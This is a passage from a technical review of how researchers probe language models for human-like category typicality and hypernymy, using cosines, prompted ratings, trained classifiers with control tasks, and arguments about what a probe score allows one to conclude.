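Shani and colleagues claim that ambiguity is too rare to matter, based on a count of WordNet senses for 943 words. The median number of senses was 2 and the mean was 3.47, but a minority of words had many more, such as "running" with 52 and "saw" and "block" with 28 each.

Counting senses doesn't show whether ambiguity affected the result. A direct test would be to recompute the correlation using only words with a single sense, but they don't report one. The category names also matter more than their small number suggests, because each is compared with every item in its category. "Tool" has eight senses, for example, and this ambiguity could distort dozens of cosines.

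Their own table contains a better argument for their view. Word2Vec also has just one vector for "saw", yet it did much better than Llama. Ambiguity may lower the scores of all the static embeddings, but it doesn't easily explain why Llama's scores are lower than Word2Vec's.

### Are models more compressed than people?

Shani and colleagues explain the weak typicality scores by compression. In their view, models learn compact statistical representations, while human categories keep detail that is useful for flexible reasoning. They measure the trade-off with

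L = complexity + β × distortion,

where β is 1 in the main analysis. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the center of its group. Complexity is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is:

complexity = log₂ N − (1/N) × sum over the groups of n log₂ n,

where N is the number of items and n the size of a group. A lower L counts as more efficient, and the k-means clusters had a lower L than the human categories.

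This result is almost guaranteed. K-means reduces distortion, so its clusters should have less of it than a grouping that people made without seeing the vectors. Complexity also puts Rosch's categories at a disadvantage, because her ten lists are of similar length. Ten equal groups have a complexity of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, the highest possible for ten groups. If k-means put half the items in one cluster and divided the rest equally among the other nine, the complexity would be only 2.58 bits. The clusters would probably have a lower L even if the vectors ordered every category exactly as people do.

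Other work on compression has more mixed results. *Evolution and Compression in LLMs* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2026) concludes that human-like categories can emerge in language models through the same principle of efficiency that shapes them in people, although some leading models develop simpler systems.

### Better vectors from similar models

Vemuri, Shah and Varma (2024), in *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?*, also used cosines, but mostly with models adapted to produce one vector for a whole word or sentence. They compared each exemplar's vector with the average vector for the exemplars in its category. They got similar results when they used the category name instead, so this choice alone is unlikely to explain Shani and colleagues' low scores.

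The human data covered 27 categories. About 250 people had 30 seconds to name as many members of a category as they could, and a member's typicality was the share of people who named it. This measure is related to rated typicality but not the same. The table gives the rank correlation averaged over categories.

| Model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| MiniLM | 0.429 |
| MPNet | 0.424 |
| GloVe | 0.421 |
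| Sentence-T5, four sizes | 0.327 to 0.406 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | 0.304 |
| RoBERTa, adapted for sentences | 0.274 |
| Word2Vec | 0.222 |
| XLNet | 0.094 |

RoBERTa's 0.274 is far above the 0.038 from its static embeddings on Rosch's norms. The two results differ in norms, training and layer, but they make it hard to treat the lower figure as a limit on what RoBERTa can represent. XLNet's low score may also come from the probe. XLNet did better than BERT on word similarity when Bommasani and colleagues averaged its token vectors over many sentences, but here it processed each exemplar's name alone.

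The results for GloVe and Word2Vec are a reason not to read too much into small differences. Word2Vec did better than GloVe on all three of Shani and colleagues' data sets, but only about half as well as GloVe here. Neither model has later layers, so the reversal must come from the version of the vectors, the human data or how the researchers compared the vectors with that data.

Vemuri and colleagues found much lower correlations for vision models, at most 0.146. Adding the scores of AlexNet, an early vision model, to those of MiniLM raised the correlation to about 0.50. But they fitted the combination to the same human data they tested it on, so some improvement was to be expected.

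### Describing a prototype

Another option is to replace the category name with a description of what a good example would be like. Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2025), in *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings*, did this for properties such as sweetness. Their method, ProtoSim, scores a banana's sweetness as

score = v("food item banana") · v("a very sweet food"),

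where v is the model's vector for a phrase and the dot stands for the sum of the products of matching entries. Including "food item" helps with ambiguous words such as "orange".

One study tested Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on 590 foods that people had rated for six tastes. The method picked which of two foods had more of a given taste. Without further training, it was right 53.5% of the time, barely better than chance. The vectors of descriptions lay in a different region from those of foods, which made comparing them unreliable.

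Kumar and colleagues then trained the model on 123 properties, such as "long river", each with seven examples and four properties that the examples lack. The training moved each description's vector toward the average of its examples. Accuracy on the tastes rose to 72.4%. In a version that also learned from human ratings of rocks, smells and music, sweetness scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.752 with people's ratings.

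The 123 properties were a small, general set, so the training is unlikely to have added information about how sweet 590 foods are. More likely, it made information already in the vectors easier to compare. Testing only the original vectors would have suggested that Llama 3 represented almost nothing about taste.

Kumar and colleagues' result shows that a low cosine between a word and a more general phrase may reveal little. The same mismatch could affect pairs such as "robin" and "bird", although Kumar and colleagues studied sweetness rather than typicality and didn't test phrases like "a very typical bird".

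### Asking for ratings

In 2019, Tom Heyman and Geert Heyman found poor agreement between static embeddings and human typicality ratings, with an average correlation of only 0.29 for Word2Vec. In 2023 they asked ChatGPT for ratings instead, and *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* reports that agreement with people was between 0.60 and 0.64. Both the model and the probe had changed, so the improvement can't be attributed to either alone.

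Gupta and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for typicality ratings in five languages. They told the model to answer as a 35-year-old living in the relevant country, explained what typicality is, and asked for a rating from 1 to 10, with decimals allowed. They ranked the exemplars by the average of ten ratings and compared this ranking with the share of people who had named each exemplar. The human norms covered eight categories, including animals, fruits and professions.

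| Language | People behind the norms | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| French | 200 university students | 0.74 |
| English (US) | 246 adults of all ages | 0.69 |
| German | 20 people, no time limit | 0.46 |
| Spanish | 284 psychology students | 0.44 |
| Portuguese | over 300 children, aged 3 to 12 | 0.17 |

The English result is the closest comparison with a vector probe, because Vemuri and colleagues used the same American norms. Their best vectors reached 0.429 over 27 categories, while GPT-4o-mini's ratings reached 0.69 over eight. Some of the difference may come from the categories and the model, and neither study tested one model using both vectors and ratings.

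The Portuguese score is low partly because the model answered as an adult while the norms came from children. The norms aren't the only problem, because the model's Portuguese ratings also had correlations below 0.39 with the human data in every other language, whereas its ratings in the other four languages all had correlations above 0.58 with the English data. The amount of training text doesn't explain the pattern well, since French had a higher score than English but makes up an estimated 2.9% of the text, compared with 28% for English.

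People who speak different languages don't fully agree on typicality. On the exemplars that all five sets of norms share, the correlation between English and French speakers was 0.71, and the lowest between any two languages was 0.25. Shani and colleagues machine-translated the American norms into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian and again found weak typicality scores. Spanish speakers may rank the typicality of vegetables differently from Americans, so differences between people could explain part of that weakness.

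### Different models, different ratings

A good result for GPT-4o-mini doesn't mean that every chat model gives human-like ratings. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models about statements such as "Ducks lay eggs". The models judged how likely a duck is to lay eggs (prevalence), how likely a bird that lays eggs is to be a duck (cue validity), and how acceptable the sentence is. These questions concern the properties of a category rather than the typicality of its exemplars, but they also test whether a model reproduces graded human judgments.

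The table shows Pearson correlations with average human ratings on 64 statements for seven of the models.

| Model | Acceptability | Prevalence | Cue validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, 7B | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
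| Qwen3.8 Flash | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

Newer models' ratings weren't always closer to people's. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash, both from 2026, were among the best on prevalence but did worse on acceptability than Gemma 2, a much smaller model from 2024. Each model gave only one whole-number rating per question, so some of the disagreement is noise. Averaged ratings from several models correlated with human prevalence ratings at 0.79 to 0.87.

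Abassy and colleagues also asked six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters for acceptability ratings and compared these with likelihood scores. The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.51 to 0.84. The average log-probability of the property, such as "lay eggs" after "Ducks", correlated with people's ratings at 0.39 to 0.46. The statements differ in every word, so their probabilities are hard to compare. Direct questions generally work poorly in small models, but they worked better here, which shows that the better probe depends on the task.

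Asking also works less well for some kinds of typicality. *Hey, guess what* (2026) compared people's and models' judgments of which everyday events are typical. Of 28 combinations of model and prompt, only GPT-5.4 with step-by-step reasoning agreed with people at a kappa above 0.4 on both typical and atypical events (0.43 and 0.51). Kappa isn't comparable with a rank correlation, but even this model was far from full agreement.

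### Naming exemplars in Italian

A researcher can also ask a model to name exemplars instead of rating them, and compare its list with people's. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* did this with 365 Italian speakers and eight models, using the same 187 concepts as in its likelihood test. People and models listed exemplars of each concept, such as kinds of dog, and the study compared the five that each produced most readily.

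The best model, Nemo with 12 billion parameters, matched 24% of people's top five answers on average. It did better for dogs, matching three of people's top five, which were Labrador, German shepherd, dachshund, chihuahua and golden retriever. Its other two answers, beagle and Siberian husky, were also valid. The study doesn't report how well two groups of Italians would match by the same measure, so it's hard to say how low 24% is.

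Some answers were plain mistakes. Even with the best model on this measure, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, 18% of the answers did not occur in a large collection of Italian text. One was "white Scotch fir", apparently modeled on the names of real firs. Other models gave "calf" as a kind of leg.

The results for this Llama model show how much the score depends on the task.

| Task for Llama 3.1, 70B | Score | Chance |
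|---|---|---|
| Name the same top five exemplars as people | 21% | – |
| Prefer the most readily named exemplar to the least (by likelihood) | 61% to 73% | 50% |
| Pick the concept, out of 187, from up to ten exemplars | 95% | 0.5% |
| Pick the broader category, out of 12, from the same exemplars | 64% | 8% |

The 95% is partly due to names that contain the answer, as "Christmas fir" contains "fir". On preference, the model was right 70% of the time when one exemplar came to people's minds far more readily than the other, and 59% when the two were close. Its likelihoods therefore carry some information about human typicality, although its lists of exemplars rarely match people's.

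### Could the models be repeating published norms?

A chat model may have been trained on the norms that researchers use to test it. If it memorized the ratings from Rosch's classic study, it could repeat them without otherwise representing how typical robins are. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) gives good reason to take this possibility seriously. It tested 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires and found that they could accurately recall the questions, score the answers, and adjust their own answers to reach a target score.

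Typicality norms are long lists of words and numbers, so they are probably harder to memorize than a short questionnaire that appears on many websites. Perfect recall would give a correlation near 1, but ChatGPT and GPT-4o-mini scored at most 0.74, which rules out perfect recall but not partial recall. Memorization alone also doesn't easily explain why GPT-4o-mini scored higher in French than in English, unless the French norms were more prominent in its training text.

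Models may predict human norms poorly even when those norms have been published. *To Words and Beyond* (2026) asked models to predict how memorable words and sentences are. Without further training, their predictions were unrelated to the human data, but a few hundred training examples were generally enough to make them agree with human norms.

The Italian data offer a cleaner test in one respect, because the researchers collected them in 2023 and tested the models before releasing the data. Agreement was low, as one would expect if high scores elsewhere came from memory. But the study didn't ask for typicality ratings, and it used narrower categories, another language and different models. Any of these differences could explain the low agreement.

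The risk that models have seen the norms in training will grow for newer models, because Shani and colleagues have put the classic norms online in a machine-readable form and the Italian data are now public too. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) recommends searching the training text of fully open models for the norms, and collecting new judgments of new words if the norms are there. OLMo 3 would suit such a test because its training data are public and researchers can access its vectors and probabilities as well as its answers. They could then use new ratings of unfamiliar exemplars, such as keas and wrens, to compare all three probes on one model.

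## Classifiers trained on the vectors

The probes so far use a model's vectors or probabilities as they are. A researcher can also train a classifier, a small program that learns to predict category membership from the vectors. It receives the vectors for thousands of word pairs, such as "robin" and "bird", with the right answer for each pair, and it adjusts its own weights until its answers match the right ones. The language model doesn't change. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new pairs.

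Training lets the classifier use the direction of membership, which cosine can't. Every robin is a bird but not every bird is a robin, yet cos(robin, bird) always equals cos(bird, robin). A bilinear classifier instead computes

score(w, v) = sum over all i and j of wᵢ × Mᵢⱼ × vⱼ,

where w and v are the two vectors and M is a table of learned weights. Suppose "robin" is (3, 1), "bird" is (1, 3), and training has produced weights that reduce the formula to w₁v₂ − w₂v₁. The score is 9 − 1 = 8 for (robin, bird) and 1 − 9 = −8 for (bird, robin), while the cosine is 0.6 in both orders.

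The classifier's training labels usually come from WordNet, so it can learn about categories from the labels as well as from the model's vectors. A high score may partly reflect what it learned from the labels.

### Learning words instead of relations

In 2015 Omer Levy and colleagues described lexical memorization, a common way for this to happen. If "animal" and "tool" are nearly always the category in the training pairs, a classifier can learn to output yes whenever either is the second word. The table applies this rule to four new pairs.

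| Pair | Right answer | Answer from the rule |
|---|---|---|
| salmon, animal | yes | yes |
| chisel, tool | yes | yes |
| salmon, chisel | no | no |
| chisel, animal | no | yes |

The rule does not compare the two words, but it fails only on the last pair. It would get a perfect score on a test set without such pairs.

Ravichander and colleagues, whose singular and plural templates gave very different results for BERT, also trained a classifier, a small neural network with one hidden layer. They made false pairs from similar categories, such as "skyscraper" with "vehicle" instead of "building", so that true and false pairs would be hard to tell apart from the category word alone. To check this, they trained another classifier on only the category word. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where chance is 50%.

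| Input | Category words also in training | Neither word in training |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, category word only | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| Static embeddings of both words (best of three kinds) | 62.5 | 58.2 |
| BERT token vectors of both words | 92.8 | 58.5 |

The exemplars were new in both columns, and the category word alone was useless, so memorizing exemplars or category words doesn't explain the 92.8%. The classifier probably learned what the vectors for each category's members have in common. This would work only if BERT's vectors for new birds resembled those for the birds in training, so the result is evidence about BERT as well as the classifier.

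The classifier didn't learn a general relation that also holds for new categories. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that BERT's vectors have no systematic pattern for hypernymy that such a classifier can find. However, their exemplars came from only nine categories, so the classifier could learn from at most eight before being tested on a new one. This makes the 58.5% result weak evidence that no general pattern exists.

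### Keeping words apart

A random split of word pairs into training and test sets can put the same word in both. "Robin" and "bird" may be a training pair while "robin" and "animal" are a test pair. To prevent this, the researcher first divides the words between the two sets, then discards any pair with one word in each.

Rodriguez and colleagues built such splits for their training experiments on questions and completions. They had about 4,000 pairs but only 44 category words. They lost almost no pairs when they reserved ten categories, such as vehicles and jewelry, for the test. When they also separated the exemplars, they lost nearly a quarter of the pairs, even though they used an algorithm to find a good division. This left 2,676 pairs for training and 419 for testing.

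Different forms of a word can also be split between the training and test sets. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) trained classifiers to pick out the tokens of a WordNet category from Pythia's whole vocabulary. In the main split, "dog" could be in the training set and "Dog" in the test set, so the study repeats the analysis with all forms of a word in the same set.

### Control tasks

When words do recur, a researcher can measure how well the classifier memorizes them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, give each word a random answer, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, and train the same kind of classifier on these answers. They then compute

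selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random answers.

Suppose the task is to say whether a word is a category or an exemplar, and 800 of 1,000 test words also occur in training. If each word is instead given a fixed random label, a classifier that memorizes every training word would get those 800 right and guess about half of the other 200 correctly, for an accuracy of 90%. A classifier that scores 92% on the real task and 88% on the random one has a selectivity of only 4 points, and memorization could explain most of its success. One that scores 90% and 60% is slightly less accurate, but its scores are much better evidence about the vectors.

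Hewitt and Liang found differences of this size when they trained classifiers to identify parts of speech from ELMo's vectors.

| Classifier | Parts of speech (%) | Random answers (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which one looks best. With a linear classifier, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

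Control tasks are still used, but the random answers have to be assigned according to whatever feature the classifier could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained classifiers on the internal states of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 during step-by-step reasoning. The classifiers could have used a state's position in the chain as a shortcut, so one control assigned a random answer to each position instead of each word.

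*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether a classifier's success on random answers comes only from the classifier. Its own probe uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier, and other tests suggested that this probe learned little of the task by itself. It still got 74.5% of randomly assigned parts of speech right. A word's vector also identifies the word, so the vectors supply part of the information needed to memorize random answers.

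### An objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple classifiers. They define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where T is the right answer, R is the vector, H(T) is the uncertainty about the answer in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the vector is known. For balanced yes-or-no answers, H(T) is 1 bit. A classifier's average loss, −log₂ of the probability it gives to the right answer, can't be lower than H(T | R), apart from sampling error. A loss of 0.4 therefore implies that the vectors hold at least 0.6 bits about the answer, and a loss of 0.2 implies at least 0.8. The best classifier gives the best estimate, however complex it is, and a deliberately simple one only underestimates.

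Pimentel and colleagues then make a more damaging argument, that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about the answer as the text does. Two different sentences almost never produce identical vectors, so in principle one could recover the sentence from its vectors. The same would be true if every word had its own random vector, since a large enough classifier could look up "robin" and return "bird". We would therefore learn something about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about BERT. Pimentel and colleagues also object that selectivity penalizes memorization, which is part of how people learn words.

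The usual reply is that researchers want to know how easily a classifier can extract the information, not whether it is there. A classifier given random vectors would have to see every word in training, whereas Ravichander and colleagues' classifier, given BERT's vectors, recognized new birds after seeing others. Pimentel and colleagues accept ease of extraction as a reasonable thing to study but point out that it lacked a rigorous definition.

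*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it takes to send the right answers to someone who already has the vectors. Without using the vectors, sending 1,000 balanced yes-or-no answers takes 1,000 bits. If a simple classifier can learn the task from a few examples, the total might be 300 bits, including the bits needed to describe the classifier. A classifier that memorized random answers would save few bits, because its description would have to contain those answers.

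*Conditional probing* (2021) measures what a vector adds to a baseline. For categories, one classifier could receive a word's static embedding and its BERT vector, and another the static embedding and zeros in place of the BERT vector. The difference in loss estimates how much usable information BERT adds. Such gains can be small. In a related comparison by Pimentel and colleagues, multilingual BERT gave a classifier more information about parts of speech than fastText's static embeddings did in only five of 11 languages.

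### Which word is the category?

Klubička and Kelleher (2023), in *Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information*, trained a classifier to identify which of two words is the category. They used pairs directly linked in WordNet, such as "north" and "direction", and included each pair in both orders. The training set had 443,494 examples and the test set had 50,000.

The study compared two kinds of static embeddings. Thematic embeddings came from ordinary text, where words often occur together because they belong to the same situation. Taxonomic embeddings came from about 9 million tokens of artificial text, made by following links through WordNet and writing down the words along the way. The table gives the AUC, where chance is 0.5. The last column shows the results when each vector's entries were replaced with random ones but its length was kept.

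| Embeddings | Both words | One word only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec, thematic | 0.916 | 0.850 | 0.504 |
| Word2Vec, taxonomic | 0.926 | 0.852 | 0.529 |
| GloVe, thematic | 0.933 | 0.852 | 0.500 |
| GloVe, taxonomic | 0.882 | 0.841 | 0.662 |

In the taxonomic GloVe vectors, length alone says something about which word is the category. Cosine would miss this completely, since it ignores length.

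The classifier could get most of each score from one word. "Direction" is usually a category, whatever the other word is, and the same words could occur in both training and test. Klubička and Kelleher argue that the classifier also compares the two words, because it did better with half of each vector (0.87 to 0.92) than with one whole vector. But it could have scored each word separately and added the scores. If the two scores were independent, followed normal curves and each had an AUC of 0.85, their sum would have an AUC of about 0.93. None of the results is more than trivially higher than that.

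The classifier also never had to reject an unrelated pair, such as "hammer" and "direction". It only had to identify the more general word in each pair, so the test is good evidence that static embeddings reflect how general a word is, but not which categories it belongs to.

How often words appear together may explain why ordinary text produces such vectors. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) reports that words closer to each other in WordNet tend to appear together more often. For example, "tree" appears with "plant" more often than with "organism". The paper shows that this pattern can produce a hierarchical arrangement of vectors.

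### Depth and distance in WordNet

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, tried to recover WordNet's hierarchy from the larger BERT. Instead of answering yes or no, their probe learns to rotate and stretch the vectors so that

depth of w ≈ squared length of Bw,

links between w and v ≈ squared length of B(w − v),

where B is the learned transformation, with a different stretching for each task. Together, depth and distance would determine membership. Suppose "bird" has a depth of 8 and "robin" and "bat" both have a depth of 10. If two links separate "robin" from "bird", exactly the difference in depth, "bird" must lie directly above "robin". If six links separate "bat" from "bird", it doesn't lie above "bat".

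The probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.882 with the true depths and 0.803 with the true distances. For randomly generated trees, the correlations were only 0.136 and 0.220, even on the training data. Predicting depth required 19 of the vectors' 1,024 dimensions, while predicting distance required 263.

Three features of the test make these high correlations easier to achieve. The depth scores cover both nouns and verbs, and WordNet's verb hierarchies are much shallower, so a probe that could only tell nouns from verbs would still get part of the order right. Common words also occur in both training and test sentences, so the probe could memorize each word's depth. The random trees don't rule this out if they differ from sentence to sentence, because then no word has a fixed depth to memorize. Finally, the distances are between words in the same sentence, whose vectors already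 contain information about each other.

In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained similar probes on language models working through tree-shaped puzzles. When they removed the dimensions that the probes had found, the models performed worse. The category studies described here did not test in this way whether the model uses what a classifier finds.

### Newer models under stricter conditions

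*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) combined several safeguards. It tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, ModernBERT (a newer masked model) and LLaDA (a diffusion model that, like ModernBERT, uses the words on both sides). The nouns came from texts in which people had marked the WordNet sense of each word. A bilinear classifier had to choose among six relations, including hypernymy and its reverse, and "unrelated".

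No word appeared in both the training and test sets in any form, and the two words of a pair never came from the same sentence. Cao and colleagues also trained the same classifier on random vectors and subtracted its score, to remove the part that could come from how common each relation is.

The table gives the results for hypernymy. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of pairs the classifier labelled as hypernymy that were correct) and recall (the share of true hypernymy pairs it found). "Both orders" is the share of pairs for which the classifier also gave the reverse relation when the words were swapped.

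| Model | F1 | F1 above random vectors | Both orders | Both orders above random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| ModernBERT, large | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| LLaDA, 8B | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| fastText | – | 0.12 | – | 0.06 |

All three models beat fastText on F1, so their vectors contain some hypernymy information that carries over to new words. But even for Llama, the classifier got both orders right for only a quarter of the pairs. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) reports a milder effect of word order in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, where swapping the words lowered the classifiers' accuracy on hypernymy by only 0.07 to 0.09. But that figure is the difference between two averages, and doesn't measure how many pairs the classifiers got right in both orders.

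Cao and colleagues trained classifiers only on direct links, such as robin and bird, and then tested them on indirect ones, such as robin and animal. Llama's vectors gave an average F1 of 0.55, just 0.15 above random vectors, and their advantage disappeared for words nine links apart.

They also removed either the word itself or its correct context from the vectors. For hypernymy, removing the word lowered Llama's F1 by 0.17 on average, and removing the context lowered it by 0.06. For ModernBERT the drops were 0.11 and 0.15. Llama's vectors therefore seem to depend more on the word itself, perhaps because they can't include anything that comes after it.

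Two details in Cao and colleagues' account of earlier work are wrong. They write that Ravichander and colleagues' classifier scored above 90% on unseen category words, but the unseen words were the exemplars. They also give about 20 dimensions for both depth and distance in Limisiewicz and Mareček's study, but that figure applies only to depth.

The low scores may partly reflect a weak probe. Llama's vectors have 4,096 entries, so the classifier learns almost 17 million weights (4,096 × 4,096) for each relation. The data contain only 3,571 different pairs of senses for hypernymy, though each occurs in many sentences. With so many weights, the classifier can fit peculiarities of the training words that don't help with new ones, and Cao and colleagues describe no penalty on large weights that would limit this. Hewitt and Liang restricted some of their classifiers to weight tables with far fewer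 free values. Doing the same here would test whether Llama's vectors or the classifier's size caused the low scores.

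## What a probe score allows one to conclude

In 2021, Misra and colleagues argued from modest correlations that text alone is not enough to teach typicality. In 2023, Renner and colleagues used higher correlations to argue that BERT predicts typicality better than earlier work had found. Both groups drew conclusions about knowledge from probe scores, and those conclusions depend on assumptions about the probe.

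### The argument from a low score

The pessimistic argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If text were enough to teach typicality, models trained on text would have learned it.
2. If they had learned it, their probabilities would closely follow human ratings.
3. Their probabilities follow human ratings only modestly.
4. Therefore, text is not enough to teach typicality.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true. The third rests on the models' correlations with Rosch's ratings, which range from 0.24 to 0.41. Misra and colleagues gave no human correlation for comparison, but even the older British adults, whose ratings agree least with Rosch's, reach 0.574. The third premise therefore holds for these models and this probe.

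This conclusion is less secure for later chat models. When researchers asked them for ratings, the best correlations were between 0.60 and 0.74, though these were measured on different norms. That doesn't prove that text is enough, because these models had also learned from people's feedback on their answers, and GPT-4o-mini had learned from images too.

The second premise assumes that the probe is adequate. Misra and colleagues explicitly assume that a model's probability for a sentence should reflect how plausible the sentence is, though they mention the counterexample that models largely ignore "not". Renner and colleagues showed that the probe was inadequate for the British norms, since other probes of the same BERT model scored higher. For Rosch's ratings, which the argument used, none of their BERT probes did better, so it is plausible but unproven that the probe was too weak.

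The first premise assumes that the models had learned everything text has to offer. The 2021 results give a reason to doubt this, because outside the ALBERT family, a model's number of parameters correlated with its agreement with people at 0.82. A still larger model might therefore have learned more from the same text. At one point Misra and colleagues limit their claim to "current computational models", and the evidence supports that narrower claim much better than one about text in general.

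Some reasons to distrust text don't depend on any probe. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme argued in 2013 that text gives a distorted picture of the world. Claire Bergey and colleagues found in 2020 that the adjectives parents use tend to describe what is unusual about a thing. But that finding concerns the properties of things, not the exemplars of a category, and distorted evidence can still be informative. If people write "flightless" about penguins because most birds fly, a good learner could infer that penguins are unusual birds.

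### The argument from a high score

A high score needs the same scrutiny. BERT-MPro, which compares clusters of token vectors, scored 0.473 on the younger British norms, but several things besides knowledge of typicality could have contributed to that score.

Word frequency alone reached 0.323 on those norms, without any language model. Choosing the best layer can also inflate a score. With 11 categories of 29 to 128 exemplars, chance alone would typically shift the average correlation at any one layer by about 0.04. If BERT's 12 layers and its input layer were all equally good and their errors were independent, the best of the 13 would score about 0.06 too high. The true effect must be smaller, because every layer scores the same words. But it is not negligible compared with BERT-MPro's lead of 0.08 over the best likelihood probe, which involved no choice of layer.

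Taking the closest of 14,400 pairs of clusters can also raise the scores of words with scattered uses. The probe also adds information from 300 Wikipedia sentences for each word. Even a BERT with random weights mixes some information from the neighboring words into each token vector, so averaging these vectors over 300 sentences would give a rough record of the words that occur near "robin". PPMI-SVD, which uses only such a record for all of Wikipedia, scored 0.236.

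Each explanation has its own test.

| Possible source of the score | Test | Result that would favor knowledge in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | Hold frequency constant with a partial correlation | The score hardly changes |
| Choice of layer | Choose the layer on some categories and test it on others | The score holds up on the new categories |
| Maximum over many pairs | Compare each exemplar with unrelated categories | Exemplars that score high for "bird" don't also score high for "furniture" |
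| Sentences used by the probe | Run the same probe, with the same sentences, on a BERT with random weights | The random model scores far lower |

A baseline should also use the same data as the probe. PPMI-SVD used all of Wikipedia, so a fairer comparison would give it the same 300 sentences per word. Renner and colleagues reported the frequency baseline and results for every layer, but no test on held-out categories or results for a random model.

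How much a score should change one's mind about whether a model has some piece of knowledge depends on how likely a model without that knowledge would be to get the same score. The table applies Bayes' rule to three probes, using invented figures and a prior probability of 50% that the model has the knowledge.

| Probe | High score if the model has the knowledge | High score if it lacks it | Chance it has the knowledge, after a low score | Same, after a high score |
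|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 95% | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| Weak | 40% | 5% | 39% | 89% |
| Too generous | 95% | 60% | 11% | 61% |

A high score from the weak probe is good evidence that the model has the knowledge being tested, but a low score is little evidence that it doesn't. With the generous probe, the low score is the better evidence. A classifier that can memorize its training words may be generous in this way, which is why researchers use control tasks. The calculation is a simplification, since knowledge of typicality comes in degrees. Even so, a researcher who defends a low score has to rule out that the probe failed to detect knowledge the model has, while one who defends a high score has to rule out that the probe succeeded without that knowledge.

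### Presence, use and report

"The model knows that a robin is a typical bird" can mean at least three things:

- **Presence:** some procedure can recover the information from the model's vectors.
- **Use:** the model's outputs depend on the information.
- **Report:** the model can give the information when someone asks for it.

Cosines and trained classifiers provide evidence that information about a category is present in a model's representations. Likelihood scores are based on the model's own predictions, so they come closer to showing that the model uses this information, though a score may agree with human ratings for another reason, such as word frequency. Direct questions test whether the model can report the information. A model that gives poor typicality ratings might still use typicality when it generalizes, for example by extending a new property to all birds more readily from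 robins than from penguins.

Philosophers and neuroscientists make a similar distinction. *Use and usability* (2026) distinguishes between information in a format that a decoder could read and information that is available to the rest of the system. For example, a brain area might hold a signal that an experimenter can decode but that no other area receives. Such a signal would not help explain the organism's behavior.

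Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three testable criteria for saying that a model's vectors represent a property when the model performs a task. The vectors must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for the task, and it must be possible for a vector to misrepresent the property. She treats these criteria as building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition.

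If a classifier can predict a property from a model's vectors, the vectors contain information about that property. To test whether the model uses this information, the researcher changes a vector so that classifiers become less certain about the property, while the predictions of classifiers for every other property stay the same. If the model then does worse at its task, it was using the information.

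The third test works in the other direction. Suppose a model predicts that bats lay eggs, and classifiers label its vector for "bat" as "bird". The researcher shifts the vector until the classifiers label it "mammal" and changes nothing else. If the model stops predicting that bats lay eggs, it had misrepresented bats as birds.

Nobody knows exactly how a model's later layers use a vector, so for these tests Harding uses classifiers as stand-ins for those layers. She admits only classifiers that the later layers could plausibly match. If the rest of the model is linear, for instance, only linear classifiers count. This is a reason to restrict a classifier's complexity even if one accepts Pimentel and colleagues' argument that the most powerful classifier best estimates the information present. She does not specify which classifiers qualify in general.

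*Representation in large language models* (2025) has nearly the same condition on information and a related one on use, but rejects the third criterion, that error must be possible, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. It also avoids tying representation to a particular task. The disagreement matters little for the category studies, since both accounts require more than a successful classifier.

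### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by deleting information from BERT's vectors. Their method trains a linear classifier to predict a property, finds the directions that the classifier relies on, and removes them. For a single direction u of length 1, the new vector is

x′ = x − (x · u)u.

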